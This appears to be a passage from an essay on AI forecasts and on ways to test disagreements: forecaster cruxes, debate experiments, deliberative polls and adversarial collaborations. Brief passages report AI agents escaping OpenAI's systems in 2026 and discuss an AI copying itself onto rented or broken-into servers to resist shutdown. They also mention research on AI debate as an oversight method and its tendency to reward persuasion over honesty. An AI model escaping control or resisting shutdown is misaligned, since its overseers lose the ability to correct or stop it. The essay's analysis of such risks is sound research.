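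Later comparisons also found superforecasters too cautious about AI. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had an interest in the result because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he judged his own forecasts too low as well.

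A different group did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, where the median forecast for tests of AI research skills was mostly right. Three quarters of these forecasters gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Most of them already followed AI closely, which may explain their accuracy better than their worry about AI does.

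Another forecast concerns the speed-up that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. METR (2025) reported a survey on whether growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. That estimate used a different measure and falls short of tripling, but it makes the superforecasters' 8% look less plausible, since more than two years remain.

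### The cruxes by December 2026

Most of the 2023 cruxes are not due to be resolved until 2030. Several concern abilities that AI might gain, and even a clear yes would have changed few people's views. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's figures were 20% and about 24%, so progress in mathematics would have made them slightly less worried.

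The question about METR remains open. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems in 2026 came close to giving the sceptics the real demonstration they had asked for. But an escape alone does not meet the study's definition, which also requires an AI that can copy itself and resist being switched off outside a controlled environment. A reader pointed out in 2024 that this wording could mean two things. An AI might rent servers from several companies so that one copy replaces another, or it might break into secure computing centres and run there, which is much harder. Unless the institute decides which it meant, the two sides could disagree about the answer.

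There is more evidence on the concerned group's favourite crux, whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds. The group gave this a 20% chance and said their median risk would fall to 6% if it happened and rise to 32% if it didn't, which implies that they meant researchers becoming less worried. So far the best-known researcher in the field has become more worried. Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported that September in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. One man's view can't settle a question about a whole group, but it makes the change that would have reassured the concerned participants less likely.

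### Whether the gap has narrowed

The sceptics' top crux was whether superforecasters as a group would become more worried. They gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and said it would raise their median estimate of the risk to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun to survey a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which makes it possible to track this question. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

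The two groups now nearly agree about what AI will be able to do. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters raised their ratings more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also includes questions on which superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do.

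| Question to the panel in 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel agrees, before 2100, that AI can outdo nearly all professionals at desk work | 80% | 80% |
| Year in which that happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year in which AI succeeds on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

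The panel members converged without a staged debate. They filled in surveys, and between the two rounds AI improved faster than most of them had forecast. In 2026 they probably still underestimated the pace of progress. The median forecast in both groups was that by the end of that year AI would be able to complete software tasks about three and a half hours long 80% of the time. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

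The evidence on catastrophe is less clear. The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June. A superforecaster could give a 70% chance to an event that kills 50 people and still put extinction far below 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, which are 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses fast. The institute defined fast progress as AI that by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These figures don't show whether the superforecasters' own estimate has risen, which was the question in the sceptics' crux.

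The panel's experts are also different people from those in the earlier studies, and much less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts their estimate of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% by 2100, which is higher than the panel's estimate even assuming fast progress. If the gap between experts and forecasters on catastrophe looks smaller than in 2022, much of the change may come from the choice of experts.

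## Experiments on debate and on joint tests by opponents

Each dispute so far happened only once, so nobody can know how it would have gone with other speakers or in another format. Researchers have tried to address this problem by comparing many similar debates, staging debates on questions with known answers, and persuading opponents to run experiments together.

### Who wins an Intelligence Squared debate

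Intelligence Squared US, which held the New York debate on the promises of AI, has used the same format for years. Two teams of two or three experts argue over a motion. Each speaker opens for seven minutes, the teams answer questions and each other for about half an hour, and each speaker closes for two minutes. As at the Munk debate, the side with the larger swing in the audience vote wins.

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed the transcripts of 108 of these debates, held between 2006 and 2015. They looked for new words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team then used at least twice. They found about ten per debate, and winners took up more of their opponents' new words than losers did. Readers checked a sample of 50. In 26 cases the second team was attacking the point, in seven it was supporting it, and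 in 13 the word didn't mark a shared point.

So audiences seem to reward speakers who answer the other side. But knowing who did so helped only a little in predicting the winner. The best version of the team's program picked the winner 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) examined whether the content of the arguments also mattered. The researchers' program sorted the speeches in 118 debates into topics and inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people was a strong topic for the abolitionists. The program predicted 74% of the winners, against 66% for one that used only features of the language, a difference of nine debates.

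Three people who did not know the results then rated the topics in 20 of the debates. They called 44% of the winners' topics strong and 30% of the losers'. This is decent evidence that better arguments help, although the raters often disagreed (their agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce).

A strong topic here is one that tends to persuade, because the program learned to judge strength from which sides had won. Neither team of researchers compared the verdicts with a correct answer, and many of the motions don't have one. The winners' speeches would look the same in these analyses even if the audience had moved towards a false claim.

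Scoring by swing only partly removes the effect of the audience's initial views, because random switching tends to shrink the larger side. Zhang and colleagues thought it removed the effect. Neither analysis used the opening vote to predict the winner, so some sides may have won because they started behind.

### Debates with a known answer

To study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, researchers have run debates on questions with known answers. One proposed method of supervision is to have two AIs argue opposite sides and let a person judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

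The 68 human judges were Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. A judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence level. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. The judge then answered again.

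| Correct answers | Two opposed AIs, before | Two opposed AIs, after | One AI, before | One AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both became about seven points more accurate after hearing a debate. The mainstream judges became less accurate after hearing one adviser, so their final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with one adviser. The sceptics' final accuracy was less than five points higher with debate, a gap that could easily be chance.

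Debate helped the mainstream judges mostly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They gave up a right answer in 23% of sessions with one adviser and 9% with two. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under either arrangement.

The value of a debate also depends on how reliable the single adviser would be. The study's detailed results show that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the lone AI argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. With debate they were right in 70%, and nobody had to know which AI was honest. On these figures, a lone adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would have served the judges better than a debate, even if they trusted it no more than they trusted this one. Governments that can find reliable advisers may therefore not need a debate, which is more useful when nobody can tell which adviser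 to trust.

The judges were still too confident after both the debates and the sessions with a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debates.

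There is good reason to doubt that these gains would carry over to a feasibility claim that nobody can yet test. Rahman and colleagues chose claims that reliable sources could verify and gave the AIs those sources, so the AI on the true side could cite a published finding. Drexler and Smalley had no such finding to cite, because nobody had measured how many reactions would work reliably. If the evidence is thin on both sides, being right is less of an advantage, and the debaters' skill and preparation matter more. The two COVID-19 origin debates, which had opposite winners, may be an example.

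The judge also has to be able to follow the argument. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used newer AI models as both debaters and judges on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate improved the verdicts only when the judging model was capable enough. Some weaker judges summarised the arguments without checking them, and made arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Judges who saw only the proposed solution and one opening criticism did just as well as those who also saw rebuttals. Intelligence Squared audiences reward the team that engages best in the discussion, but an exciting exchange may not help a judge get the answer right.

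Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, object that debate trains AIs to persuade the judge, which is not always the same as being honest. They propose having the AIs work together to resolve the disagreement. Disagreement may still be useful when the answer lies in the future. In *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions*, people's inaccurate forecasts improved after they talked to a language model that disagreed with them. But those forecasts were about events that happen soon enough to score, while whether a technology is possible may stay unknown for decades.

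### What equal time hides

A debate normally gives each side the same amount of time, regardless of how many experts hold its view. Critics of journalism call this false balance when it makes a settled question look open. In 2016 Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, published experiments on how much this misleads people.

Koehler used the opinions of a panel of leading economists whom the University of Chicago regularly polls. They largely agreed on some questions, such as a carbon tax, and were divided on others, such as the minimum wage. Everyone in the experiment saw how many economists took each position. Some people also read a comment from one economist on each side, and they perceived less difference in agreement between the two kinds of question, even though the comments gave no information about how many economists agreed.

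Megan Imundo and David Rapp later found a similar effect with climate change. People who read opposing arguments of equal prominence became less sure that scientists agreed. Reminding them of the consensus weakened the effect, so organisers might reduce the problem by stating expert opinion alongside a debate. Koehler's result suggests that giving only the numbers would not eliminate the problem.

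This affects how to read several earlier cases. A newcomer to the quantum computing exchange saw one sceptic and one believer, although most specialists agreed with Harrow. The Baltimore sessions on cold fusion had many speakers, so a reporter who sat through them could see how lopsided the results were. A two-person debate that May would not have shown this, even if both speakers had been excellent.

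The experiments on false balance treat expert opinion as the standard, which works only where somebody has polled the experts and the majority is probably right. Nobody had polled chemists about molecular assemblers in 2003. Rahman and colleagues did not compare their debates with telling the judges what most experts thought, which might have worked better than both arrangements they tested.

### Deliberative Polls

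In the debates that ended with a vote, the audience mostly listened. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, designed the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite some of them to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants get a briefing that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. They discuss it in small groups with a trained moderator and agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. At the end they answer the original survey again.

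Opinions often change a lot in these polls. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas held eight of them about where their power should come from, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average. In 2017, South Korea used a similar process to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. In the first survey, 37% of the 471 participants wanted to finish them, 28% wanted to stop, and the rest were undecided. In the final survey, when they had to choose, 59.5% voted to finish them and 40.5% to stop. The government resumed construction.

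The participants in South Korea also favoured reducing the country's dependence on nuclear power in the long run, so they had not simply come to support one side. A before-and-after vote on a single motion would not have shown this.

A larger American event in 2019 had a control group, which the Munk vote and the Harvard survey lacked. More than 500 registered voters met in Texas to discuss immigration, health care and other national issues, while the control group only answered the surveys. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals. Republican support for requiring illegal immigrants to leave before applying to return legally fell from nearly 80% to about 40%. A year later the participants' voting still differed from the control group's. Fishkin and his colleagues attributed this to a lasting rise in political engagement, so it doesn't prove that people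 kept their new opinions on each proposal.

This is much better evidence of persuasion than a debate vote. But participants read, talked and questioned experts over the same weekend, so it's hard to tell which of these persuaded them. The organisers also decide what counts as balanced, and a briefing that gave two sides equal space on a settled question would recreate Koehler's problem. Most of the questions were about what a country should do, so the change in opinion isn't evidence that people became more accurate.

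Fishkin's format asks for individual answers and does not require the group to agree. Davies and Chandler (2011), in *Online Deliberation Design*, point out that groups that must reach a collective decision face more pressure to achieve mutual understanding and are harder to stop at a set time. Newer experiments have tried to produce a shared position with AI. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes a system called the Habermas Machine, which turns people's written opinions into group statements and revises them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. This shows that the system writes acceptable summaries, but it does not show that anyone changed their mind.

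### Opponents who design the test together

Audiences and members of the public usually have little to lose by changing their minds, but scientists who have built careers on a theory have more. In adversarial collaborations, these scientists commit to a test in advance. The project on AI risk had to rely on forecasts and cruxes, but in other sciences opponents can often test their disagreement with an experiment.

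The most ambitious recent example is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

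The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. The same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it.

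Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. This test was weaker because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas that mattered most. The theory did pass the agreed test of whether activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture.

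Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and printed each side's interpretation after their own. They noted that a theorist could keep the mathematical core of either theory and change only the claim about where in the brain it applies. The theorist would then have revised a prediction while still believing the theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data.

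The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who pioneered this kind of collaboration and advised the project, had warned that the results would change nobody's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory (Monash Lens, *How does consciousness work?*). But he also thought other scientists might change theirs (Nautilus, *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*). Researchers from both camps have kept working together, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out their plan for a further test in monkeys and mice.

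Psychologists have argued for decades over whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), who wrote *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, included supporters of all three views. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and could all accept only one, which was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again.

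In the first study, liberals raised their ratings by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People at the political extremes also moved slightly less than moderates. All of these differences are tiny, and the opponents agree on their size and direction but not on how to interpret them. Those who believe conservatives are more rigid can cite a difference that appeared in both studies, while the other side can reply that it is close to zero.

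The opponents chose not to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, because any cut-off seemed arbitrary. I think that was a mistake, because even an arbitrary threshold would have committed each side to an interpretation before the results came in. The opponents' views of the data converged. Bowes and colleagues wrote that researchers, "including us", may need to update their beliefs, but they did not measure whether any of them had.

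The clearest change of mind came in a narrower dispute. People tend to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority, and two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when that group is also a minority where the viewer lives. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract each camp's claims, find the central disagreements and suggest experiments. The researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. The overestimate was larger when the faces belonged to a local minority. After the two camps saw this result, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

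The data persuaded people here, and the collaboration made that possible by producing an experiment that both camps accepted. The question was also narrow enough for two experiments to answer, unlike the nature of consciousness. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

These three projects fit the wider pattern in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. A third reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough, and nobody said that the results had favoured the other side. One of the neutral arbiters had never "seen anybody entirely change their mind", but thought the results so far had not justified such a change, since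 they usually showed that both sides had exaggerated.

Even these figures probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and they answered from memory. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, who wrote the survey with a third researcher, also promote the method and took part in both the rigidity and the minority salience projects.
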